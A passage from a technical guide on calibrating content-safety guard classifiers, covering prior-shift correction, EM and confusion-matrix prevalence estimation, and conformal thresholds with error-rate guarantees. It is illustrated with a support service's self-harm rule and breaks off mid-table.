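Suppose a guard calibrated at a prevalence of 30% gives a message a score of 0.90, which corresponds to odds of 9. If prevalence falls to 6%, the prior odds fall from 0.429 to 0.064, a factor of 0.149. Multiplying the original odds by this factor gives new odds of 1.34, or a probability of 0.57. The message's wording is as strong evidence of unsafe content as before, but safe messages now make up a much larger share of the messages that receive this score.

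The correction lowers every score by 1.90 on the log-odds scale. The ranking doesn't change, and a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0.87 on the original ones. Batch calibration, described earlier, is the special case that sets $\pi_1$ to one half.

The correction requires scores that are calibrated at $\pi_0$. If only 70% of the messages scoring 0.90 were unsafe at the old prevalence, the correct probability at a prevalence of 6% would be 0.26, instead of the 0.57 that the correction gives. The share of unsafe examples in a guard's training data is a poor substitute for $\pi_0$, because training may not have left the scores calibrated at that share.

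### Estimating the new share from flags

The simplest estimate of $\pi_1$ uses only the share of new traffic that the guard flags, $F$. With miss rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$F = (1-m)\,\pi_1 + f\,(1-\pi_1) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi_1 = \frac{F-f}{1-m-f}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, to correct for errors in diagnostic tests. The same approach works for any number of classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their version black-box shift estimation and prove bounds on its error. The method puts the guard's verdicts on labeled source data into a confusion matrix $C$, whose entries are the shares of examples with each combination of verdict and true label. If $\mu$ lists the share of each verdict in the new traffic, then

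$$w = C^{-1}\mu$$

gives, for each class, the ratio of its new share to its old one. For a guard with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false positive rate, source data that are 30% unsafe, and a new flag rate of 7.28%, the weight for unsafe messages is 0.2. The new prevalence is therefore 0.2 × 30%, or 6%.

The method counts only verdicts, so it works even when the scores are badly calibrated. It assumes label shift and requires source examples of every class that appears in the new traffic. The matrix must also be invertible, which holds for two classes as long as the guard flags unsafe and safe messages at different rates.

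When unsafe messages are rare, small mistakes about the false positive rate matter more than mistakes about the miss rate. Suppose the operator believes $f$ is 2% when it is really 3%. At a true prevalence of 6%, the estimate would be 7.1%, but at 0.5% it would be 1.6%, more than three times the true value. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content every day. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to correct the measured share once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share. At the support service, the false positive rate is more than a quarter of the measured share, even by the developer's definition.

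Sampling error can also push the flag rate below $f$, which makes the estimate negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out a more general danger: with few labeled examples, the estimated matrix can come close to having no inverse, and the weights can then be arbitrarily wrong. Their regularized version estimates the departure from no shift, $\theta = w - 1$, by minimizing

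$$\lVert \hat{C}\theta - \hat{b} \rVert + \Delta\,\lVert\theta\rVert$$

where $\hat{b}$ is the difference between the verdict shares in the new traffic and in the source data, and $\Delta$ sets the strength of a penalty on large shifts. The final weights are $1 + \lambda\theta$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example above, $\lambda = 0.5$ would move the prevalence halfway from 30% to 6%, to 18%.

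In their image experiments with small unlabeled samples, such partial weights gave at least 10% better accuracy than either full weights or none. But an estimate of 18% is still three times the true prevalence, so pulling the estimate toward the old share isn't always cautious. An operator also has plenty of unlabeled traffic and is instead short of labeled examples for the confusion matrix.

### Estimating it from the scores

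Reducing each score to a flag discards information, since a score of 0.99 is much stronger evidence than 0.51. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the unknown labels and estimating the quantity that depends on them:

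1. Start with the old prevalence, $\pi_0$, as the estimate of the new one.
2. Apply the prior-odds correction to every message in the new traffic, using the current estimate as $\pi_1$.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next estimate of prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the guard in the example outputs only two probabilities, calibrated at 30% prevalence: 0.951 for flagged messages and 0.042 for the rest. On traffic with a flag rate of 7.28%, EM's estimate of the unsafe share goes from 30% to 10.8%, 7.3%, 6.4% and 6.1%, and settles at 6%. With only two possible scores, EM gives the same answer as the confusion matrix, so its advantage comes from graded scores.

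Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two equally common classes. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 cases and applied it to test sets of 1,000 in which one class made up between 10% and 90%. When the true share was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. At 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. Adjusting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy at the 10% share from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. But accurate probabilities require a more precise estimate of the share than yes-or-no decisions do. Using 14.7% when the true share is 10% makes the odds of that class about 55% too high for every case.

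Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proved that the likelihood is concave, so EM finds the global maximum.

### Why the estimate depends on calibration

EM uses the classifier's scores as probabilities without correcting them, so Alexandari and colleagues first calibrate the scores on held-out source data, using a temperature and a separate intercept for each class. With two classes, this bias-corrected temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling.

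They compared EM with the two confusion-matrix methods on two image datasets, resampling the test images by class to create label shift. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. Its test had a strong shift and used 2,000 labeled examples for calibration. The other dataset consists of eye images graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Its test used 500 labeled examples, and the healthy share rose from 73% to 90%. The confusion-matrix methods used graded scores instead of verdicts.

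| Data | Calibration | EM | Black-box | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 10.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature | 9.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | bias-corrected | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Retinopathy | none | 89.9 | 104.4 | 36.0 |
| Retinopathy | temperature | 80.8 | 95.5 | 35.2 |
| Retinopathy | bias-corrected | 22.7 | 55.2 | 38.4 |

Without calibration, EM was the worst method on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling hardly helped, but adding the intercepts made EM the best method on both datasets, except that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularized method had a lower error when the shift was mild and the sample large. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports a newer estimator that beats EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

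The starting value $\pi_0$ also matters. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, when nothing has shifted, EM returns the original prevalence only if $\pi_0$ is the average of the calibrated scores on source data. If the operator instead uses the share of positive labels, and it differs from that average, EM counts the difference as a shift. In the retinopathy test with 90% healthy images and 500 labels, EM after temperature scaling improved accuracy by 1.6 points with $\pi_0$ from average scores and lowered it by 91.4 points with $\pi_0$ from labels. After bias-corrected scaling, the choice made no difference, because the intercepts make the average score match the label share.

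Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* why calibration has such a large effect, and their two-class example translates easily to a guard. Suppose half the source messages are unsafe and the guard classifies 90% of each class correctly. In new traffic with 6% unsafe messages, it flags 14.8%. If the guard reports 90% confidence in its verdicts, EM returns 6%. If it reports 95%, EM underestimates the number of false alarms, counts the surplus as unsafe messages and returns 10.9%. If it reports 80%, the expected false alarms outnumber the flags, and EM returns 0. The error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy.

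Garg and colleagues also prove that calibrated scores and an invertible confusion matrix are enough for the EM estimate to converge to the true value as unlabeled data accumulate. They divide the finite-sample error into one part that shrinks with more unlabeled data and another, caused by miscalibration, that does not. For an operator with millions of unlabeled messages and a few hundred labeled ones, almost all of the error comes from miscalibration.

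The same analysis explains why the confusion matrix gives weaker results. Replacing each score with the share of unsafe messages among those with the same verdict is a coarse form of calibration. When Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on scores coarsened this way, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. With finer calibration, its squared error was two to ten times lower.

All these experiments simulated the shift by changing only the class proportions. They are good evidence about which estimator to use when label shift holds, but they don't show what happens when it doesn't.

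### When the definition has changed

At the support service, the guard flags 7.28% of traffic. The developer's published error rates might be a 10% miss rate and a 2% false positive rate, and inverting them gives

$$\frac{0.0728-0.02}{1-0.10-0.02} = 0.06$$

But only 2% of the messages are violations under the local definition. EM also wrongly estimates 6% when it starts from scores calibrated to the developer's definition. If those scores were already calibrated at 6% prevalence, the correction factor is 1, and flagged messages keep a probability of 0.742 even though only 24.7% of them are violations.

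More traffic or a better estimator wouldn't help. Like the label-free corrections described earlier, these methods have no information about the local rule, because unlabeled messages are a sample from $P(x)$ and the rule determines $P(y \mid x)$. They correctly estimate the share of messages the developer would consider unsafe, but the service needs the share that is unsafe under the local rule.

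The available tests for shift can't detect this problem either. Saerens and colleagues compare the likelihood of the new traffic at the old and new prevalence, and in their simulations this test detected every change in class shares without a false alarm. Lipton and colleagues compare the distribution of the classifier's verdicts before and after. To check the label-shift assumption, they also suggest reweighting the source examples by the estimated $w$ and testing whether the result resembles the new traffic. All of these procedures compare only messages or scores, so traffic that perfectly resembled the developer's data would pass them all, even though the service allows two thirds of the messages the developer calls unsafe.

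If the definition of unsafe content has changed, knowing the true local prevalence isn't enough, and the operator has to fit the intercept to local labels. Moving the prior from 6% to 2% multiplies the odds by 0.32, which lowers the probability that a flagged message is unsafe from 0.742 to 0.479, but the correct value is 0.247. The correction assumes that allowed messages still look like the developer's safe ones, when they now include 400 messages about self-harm that raise the false positive rate from 2% to 5.6%. Fitting an intercept to local labels shifted the log-odds by −2.08, while the two prevalences imply a shift of only −1.14.

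Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the Rogan–Gladen estimator as unbiased when test and calibration data have different distributions. That holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in both, which is unlikely under a new rule. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample narrows the interval, but the estimate still assumes that error rates carry over.

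### What a few local labels add

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of messages and count the violations. In a sample of 200, the service can expect about four. If it finds exactly four, the estimate is 2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5.0%. This interval is wide, and the odds at its two ends differ nearly tenfold, but it excludes 6%. If the true share were 6%, the sample would contain about 12 violations on average, and four or fewer would turn up less than 1% of the time.

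The same labels provide local error rates for the flag formula. With the true local values, it gives the right answer:

$$\frac{0.0728-0.0559}{1-0.10-0.0559} = 0.02$$

The error rates from 200 labels are uncertain, however. For $n$ unlabeled messages, $n_0$ labeled allowed messages and $n_1$ labeled violations, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{F(1-F)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_1}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

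With unlimited unlabeled traffic, $n_0 = 196$ and $n_1 = 4$, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. Counting violations in the same 200 labels gives a standard error of 1.0 point. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels yield an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, which is useful for a judge that marks 30% of answers correct but not for estimating a prevalence of 2%.

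A better way to use the flags is to estimate the share of violations separately among flagged and unflagged messages, then weight each estimate by that group's share of all traffic. This lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points. Averaging the probabilities from a local Platt fit over all unlabeled traffic does much the same with graded scores.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) shows how much human labels can change such an estimate. A model classified 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. Adjusting the results using a human-reviewed sample lowered the estimated share of logs in the "uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7%. The intervals for rarer categories stayed wide because the reviewed sample was small.

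### Fitting locally, then correcting for prevalence

Label-shift correction becomes useful once the scores are calibrated to the local definition of unsafe content. It can then adjust for a difference in the share of unsafe content between the operator's labeled data and later traffic, because the same definition applies to both.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, analyze a two-stage method of this kind. It fits a calibration curve on plentiful labels from one period or place, then uses a few labels from another only to estimate the new class shares and apply the prior-odds correction. In a simulation with 1,000 labels at 50% prevalence and 100 at 10%, they measured the mean squared distance from the ideal probabilities:

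| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Curve from the 1,000 old labels, no correction | 0.019 |
| Prior-odds correction of the uncalibrated scores | 0.026 |
| New curve from the 100 new labels | 0.051 |
| Old curve plus prior-odds correction | 0.0034 |

In theory, the number of new labels needed to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for the two-stage method and $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for fitting a new curve. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes 100 times as many labels with the two-stage method, compared with 1,000 times as many when fitting a new curve.

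The comparison puts refitting at an unnecessary disadvantage. Sun and colleagues fitted every curve by sorting scores into bins, and 100 labels allow only a few bins. Their simulated scores follow two normal distributions with equal variance, the case in which Platt scaling is exactly right, so a Platt fit to the 100 new labels would probably have done much better than 0.051. Keeping the old curve is still plausibly better for an operator whose new sample contains only two or three violations.

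With EM, the second stage needs no new labels at all. The whole procedure is then:

1. Label a random sample of traffic under the local definition and fit an intercept or a Platt curve. A deliberately enriched sample needs an offset first.
2. Apply the curve to all traffic from the same period and record the average probability as $\pi_0$.
3. In a later period, apply the same curve and run EM from $\pi_0$ to estimate $\pi_1$.
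4. Shift every log-odds by the difference between the log-odds of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$.

Suppose violations at the support service double to 4% of traffic, while violations and allowed messages each look the same as before. The flag rate rises from 7.28% to 8.97%. The correction raises the predicted probability that a flagged message is a violation from 0.247 to 0.401, which matches the new share of violations among flagged messages. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applies similar reweighting to conformal guarantees.

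If the operator has only flags, it can track changes in prevalence with

$$\pi_1 = \pi_0 + \frac{F_1-F_0}{1-m-f}$$

where $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the old and new flag rates and both error rates are local. The false positive rate, the main source of error in estimating the level, largely cancels out of the change. The miss rate is still a weak point. If the service had found three of its four labeled violations among the flags, it would put the miss rate at 25% instead of 10% and overestimate the rise by about a fifth. An error in $\pi_0$ also carries over, since the formula only adds a change to it.

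Both versions assume that the mix of allowed messages stays the same, which is often doubtful when a rule bans only some messages on a topic. Suppose news coverage of a suicide doubles the allowed messages about self-harm from 400 to 800 a day, while total traffic and the number of violations stay the same. The flag rate rises to 10.8%, and the formula estimates prevalence at 6.2% when it is still 2%. Splitting allowed messages into two classes doesn't fix this. The guard scores encouragement of self-harm the same way as other talk of it, so the three-class confusion matrix has no inverse. The service needs either a second score that separates these two kinds of message or a new random sample to label.

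## Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Every adjustment described so far estimates the probability of a violation, and the estimate can be off by an unknown amount. Many operators only need a threshold that limits one kind of error, for example one at which the guard misses no more than 5% of violations. Conformal calibration sets such a threshold directly from locally labeled messages, even if the scores are uncalibrated and whatever their distribution. It requires that the labeled messages and later ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent random draws from the same traffic meet this condition.

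### A limit on missed violations

To hold the miss rate to a target $\alpha$, the operator needs only labeled violations:

1. Sort the scores of $n$ local violations from lowest to highest.
2. Compute $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, that is, $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, and flag every message at or above it. If $k$ is 0, flag everything.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. With fewer than 19 violations, $k$ is 0 and the rule can't give a useful threshold for that target.

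The proof is a short argument about ranks. Suppose a new violation arrives and no two scores are equal. If the new violation is exchangeable with the labeled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the combined order. The guard misses it only if it takes one of the $k$ lowest positions, so

$$P(S_{\text{new}} < s_{(k)}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest labeled score. Ties can only reduce the miss rate, because the guard flags messages that score exactly at the threshold.

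In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested this rule on two public image detectors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%. Sandireddy then randomly split 4,306 images in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. For targets of 10%, 5% and 1%, the average miss rate was always at or just below the target. The threshold needed for the 5% target differed between the detectors, typically 0.277 for one and 0.420 for the other.

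The rule limits the miss rate, but the false alarm rate depends on how good the detector is. With a target miss rate of 5%, false alarm rates were 1.2% to 3.0%, but with a target of 1% they rose to 6.7% to 21.9%. Some images of fire had a score of zero, and a threshold low enough to catch those would flag everything. A text guard has the same problem if its developer never trained it on a category the operator forbids.

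The limit also applies to violations as a whole, not to each kind. At the 5% target, Sandireddy's detectors caught over 99% of images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of images with smoke alone. An operator who needs the limit to hold for every kind can apply the rule to each kind separately and use the lowest resulting threshold. This requires enough labeled examples of each kind and raises the false positive rate.

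### A limit on false positives

To limit false positives, the operator takes $n$ allowed messages and sets the threshold at their $k$-th highest score, with the same $k$. The guard flags only messages that score above this threshold. With 490 allowed messages and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 24th-highest score. By the same rank argument, a new allowed message scores above it with probability at most 24/491, or 4.9%.

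Some papers express this rule as a conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the new message's score, and the $s_i$ are the allowed messages' scores. Flagging a message when $p(x) \le \alpha$ is the same as flagging it when $s(x)$ is above the $k$-th highest $s_i$.

The local definition affects both rules only through the choice of calibration messages. Suppose the support service wants a false positive rate of 2% and calibrates on messages that the developer's definition counts as safe. It would get a threshold of about 0.5, where the local false positive rate is 5.6%, because the developer's safe messages don't include the 400 daily messages that talk about self-harm without encouraging it. If it calibrates on locally allowed messages instead, the rate stays within 2%, but the guard misses many violations. Two percent of 9,800 allowed messages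 is 196, so the guard can flag at most 49% of the 400 messages that talk about self-harm. Since it scores messages that encourage self-harm the same way, it misses at least 51% of violations.

The definition of a failure can even be one person's judgment. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot's runs and stop any that looked unsafe. They then calibrated a warning system to miss at most a chosen share of the failures that this person would have stopped. The system would have been more cautious if the person had been.

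The labels define what counts as a violation, so mistakes in them move the threshold. If five of the 99 "violations" are actually ordinary messages, they probably have the five lowest scores. The threshold then drops into the range where ordinary messages score, and the guard flags many of them. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) confirms that label noise can make this kind of threshold too conservative and derives a correction. For a small set, it's simpler to have a second person check the few labels nearest the threshold.

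An operator can use both limits together by clearing messages below the miss-rate threshold, acting automatically on those above the false-positive threshold, and sending the rest to a reviewer. A better guard would leave fewer messages for review. If the support service chose limits of 5% for misses and 2% for false positives, at least 46% of its self-harm messages, or about 276 a day, would go to a reviewer.

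### What the threshold doesn't tell the operator

Neither rule gives the probability that a flagged message is a violation. At a threshold of 0.5, the support service's guard misses 10% of violations, and 25% of its flags are correct. If violations became ten times rarer but otherwise looked the same, the guard would still miss 10% of them, and only about 3% of its flags would be correct. A conformal p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of allowed messages score at least as high as the message being tested, not that the message has a 1% or a 99% chance of being a violation.

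A limit on the error rate over all messages would be of little use for a guard. If 2% of traffic breaks the rules, a guard that never flags anything has an error rate of only 2%. The limits above avoid this problem because each applies to a single class.

A strictly increasing adjustment doesn't change the ranking of the scores, so a Platt curve with a positive slope leads to the same flags as the unadjusted scores. The operator can therefore use the same labels to fit that curve and choose the threshold. But a new combination of category scores can change the ranking, so an operator who fits one needs separate labels to choose the threshold.

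In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) found that calibration mattered little for this purpose. They used a score to decide when a simple model could replace an expensive one. Recalibrating the score cut its expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of cases sent to the simple model by at most 2.5 percentage points.

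### Average guarantees and guarantees for one calibration set

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator could have drawn. The operator has only one, and its threshold may be worse than average. If the scores are continuous and the violations are independent draws, the true miss rate at the $k$-th lowest score follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{miss rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k)$$

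When the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ calibration scores, the true miss rate has a mean of $k/(n+1)$ across calibration sets. For the fifth-lowest of 99 scores, the mean is exactly 5%, but the true miss rate ranges from 2.0% to 9.0% across the middle 90% of calibration sets.

The chance of exceeding the target comes from the binomial distribution. The true miss rate at the $k$-th lowest score exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ violations fall in the lowest $\alpha$ of the distribution of scores, so

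$$P(\text{miss rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The table applies this to 99 violations and a limit of 5%. The last column gives an upper bound on the true miss rate that holds for 95% of calibration sets.

| Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Second-lowest | 2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
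| Third-lowest | 3% | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| Fourth-lowest | 4% | 26.5% | 7.6% |
| Fifth-lowest | 5% | 44.5% | 9.0% |

Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score satisfies the average guarantee, but the miss rate would exceed 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets. An operator that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the miss rate at or below 5% has to use the second-lowest score, which produces more false positives.

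The upper bounds in the table are exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds. For example, a threshold at the second-lowest score misses one of the 99 labeled violations. Its upper bound is 4.7%, the highest true miss rate that would still give a 5% chance of at most one miss in 99.

This method of choosing a rank is the umbrella algorithm that Tong, Feng and Li (2016) introduced in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman–Pearson classification aims to limit one type of error and then make the other as small as possible. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. When they chose the threshold whose measured error was just within 5%, the true error was within 5% for only about half the datasets, and cross-validation did no better. With the umbrella algorithm, the true error was within the limit for at least 95% of the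 datasets.

The stronger guarantee is harder to get when violations are rare. If the support service labels 500 random messages and finds ten violations, a 10% limit on the average miss rate puts the threshold at the lowest of the ten violations' scores. The true miss rate still has a 35% chance of exceeding 10%, and the operator has no lower-scoring violation to use instead. Allowed messages are plentiful, so the stronger guarantee is easier to get for false positives. With 490 allowed messages, 95% confidence in a 5% limit means setting the threshold at the 17th-highest score instead of the 24th.

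Tong and colleagues also applied their method to forecasts of mass killings by governments, where only 60 of 6,365 cases were positive. For their best model, they suggest a limit of 20% on missed killings, with 90% confidence, if analysts can accept up to 40% false alarms. This limit is much higher than 5%, but it is realistic with so few positive cases.

More calibration data narrow the range of true error rates but don't make the true error any less likely to exceed the limit. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) ran 10,000 trials of conformal risk control, a generalization of the rule above, in each of two settings. With ten simulated calibration examples and a limit of 40%, the true error exceeded the limit in 20.92% of trials. With 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection in which each image shows several kinds of object, the share of missed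 objects exceeded its limit in 43.76% of trials. The error exceeded the limit less often with ten examples because the rule allows for one extra worst-case error, which matters a lot in such a small set. This allowance kept the average error at 33.6%, well below the limit. With 1,000 examples it has almost no effect, so the error is nearly as likely to be above the limit as below it.

Snell and Griffiths' rule accounts for uncertainty about the calibration set and is designed to exceed the limit in at most 5% of trials. It exceeded the limit in 0.11% and 5.11% of trials in the two experiments. On the photographs, the model had to list slightly more objects per image, 3.04 on average instead of 2.93. When each outcome is either a hit or a miss, the rule reduces to the Beta distribution above and selects the same score, the second-lowest of 99.

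Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) report the same behavior for guard scores in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They calibrated thresholds for Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, once with the average guarantee and once with the stronger one. Both thresholds kept false alarms within the limit, and the one with the stronger guarantee was more cautious, as expected. But Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On another dataset, a small model that its developers had fine-tuned for that data caught nearly all the unsafe conversations.

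Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm if the guard flags any part of a safe conversation. The whole conversation is the right unit when a single flag ends it. If errors were independent, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate for single messages could interrupt up to 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. To calibrate for whole conversations, the operator can give each one the highest score among its messages and then apply the same rule.

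### Misses of different severity, and limits on precision

Some misses are worse than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to any loss with an upper limit $B$ that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a guard, let $L_i(t)$ be the harm from violation $i$ at threshold $t$: zero if the guard flags it, and its severity if not. The operator uses the highest threshold for which

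$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Adding $B$ amounts to counting the next violation as a miss of maximum severity. With 99 violations, $\alpha = 5\%$ and a maximum severity of 1, the total severity of missed violations can be at most 4. That allows four missed violations of severity 1 or 20 of severity 0.2. If all violations have severity 1, this is the same as the earlier rule.

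The method is not much stricter than the limit requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$. With 99 violations and a limit of 5%, the expected loss is between 3% and 5%.

Precision doesn't fit this scheme, since a stricter threshold usually improves it but can also make it worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator sets. Two later papers partly relax the requirement that the loss change in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the limit holds approximately if the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the underlying requirement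 is stability, which means roughly that the result changes little when one example is left out.

For an operator with a few hundred labels, the method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, is more practical. It works for precision and gives the stronger kind of guarantee. A version for guards goes as follows:

1. Before looking at the labels, list the candidate thresholds, starting with the one most likely to meet the target.
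2. For the first threshold, compute a p-value: the chance of a result at least this good if the threshold did not meet the target.
3. If the p-value is at most 5%, accept the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.
4. Use any accepted threshold.

Suppose an operator wants at least 90% of its flags to be correct. If a threshold flags 29 labeled messages and all are violations, the p-value is $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, and the threshold passes. If one of the flagged messages is not a violation, the threshold needs 46 flags to pass. The operator should therefore start with a threshold that it expects to flag enough messages, rather than the strictest one, which may flag too few to pass even if they are all violations.

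The procedure is valid without a correction for testing many thresholds because it stops at the first failure. Uddin and colleagues cite the same principle, but their algorithm starts at the lowest threshold and continues past failures until one passes. Each further attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so their argument doesn't establish the level of confidence they claim. An operator who copies the method should start at a strict threshold and work down, stopping at the first failure.

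*Learn then Test* can also impose several limits at once, by accepting a threshold only if it passes a test for each limit. The procedure may accept none. If the support service asked for a miss rate below 15% and a false positive rate below 3%, no threshold would satisfy both, because keeping the false positive rate below 3% means missing at least 26% of violations. With 95% confidence, the procedure would return nothing, and the service would know that it needed a better score.

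### ConformalGuard and coarse scores

All these rules choose among the scores that the guard actually produces, so they work poorly if it produces only a few. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, examined this with 39,935 public emails. They aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails and compared three ways of scoring:

- BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on 26,202 of the emails, produced 1,176 distinct scores.
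- Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to return a probability of phishing, produced 11.
- GPT-4o, with the same prompt, produced 10.

For each scorer, they used 3,742 validation emails to set one threshold on the raw scores, one after temperature scaling and one after isotonic regression. They set the conformal threshold on a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. Most of the unwanted emails in the corpus were ordinary spam, not phishing.

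| Scorer | False positives, raw or temperature | False positives, isotonic | False positives, conformal | Recall, raw | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

For the two prompted models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression produced the same decisions as the raw scores. With only 11 possible scores, there are few places to put a threshold, and neither method can separate emails that have the same score. Temperature scaling changes all 11 values but keeps their order, so the threshold still falls between the same two scores.

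The conformal threshold cut Claude's false positives from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the comparison probably overstates what conformal calibration adds. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. At a true false positive rate of 4.0%, about 68 of them would have been above the threshold, while a 1% limit allows 17. Chance can't explain a gap that large if the validation and test emails came from the same mix. Tied scores are a more likely cause. If the 99th percentile of legitimate scores falls within a large block of equal scores, flagging everything at or above that percentile flags the whole block. The conformal rule counts the whole block before flagging any of it, and an operator who did the same on the validation set would probably have chosen a similar threshold. Bista and colleagues note that a raw threshold can reproduce the conformal decisions exactly, and that the advantage is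 finding it before deployment.

Coarse scores also explain the large loss of recall. GPT-4o had possible thresholds with false positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5% but none in between, so meeting a 1% limit meant using the 0.1% threshold. For Claude, recall was 4.0% at a limit of 0.1%, 72.9% at 0.5%, and 87.5% at both 1% and 5%.

Bista and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4o. First, they ran the model three times with random sampling and averaged the scores, which produced 105 distinct values and raised recall to 73.2% with 0.5% false positives. The averaging was essential, because a single random run had a recall of only 28.5%, worse than the original. It also triples the cost of every message. Second, they broke ties at random, which raised recall to 80.0% with 1.1% false positives. However, 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could be flagged on one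 run and cleared on the next, which would be hard to defend to a user whose message was blocked.

Logits usually give a finer scale than a probability the model is asked to state, so the operator should use them when they are available. Guards that reason before their verdict are the exception, since nearly all their scores can be 0 or 1. If such a guard scores 10% of violations and most allowed messages at 0, a 5% limit on misses puts the threshold at 0, and the guard flags everything.

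The size of the calibration set mattered less for the average than for the spread. Bista and colleagues drew smaller sets from their 2,000 legitimate emails and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the results for BERT:

| Legitimate emails | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
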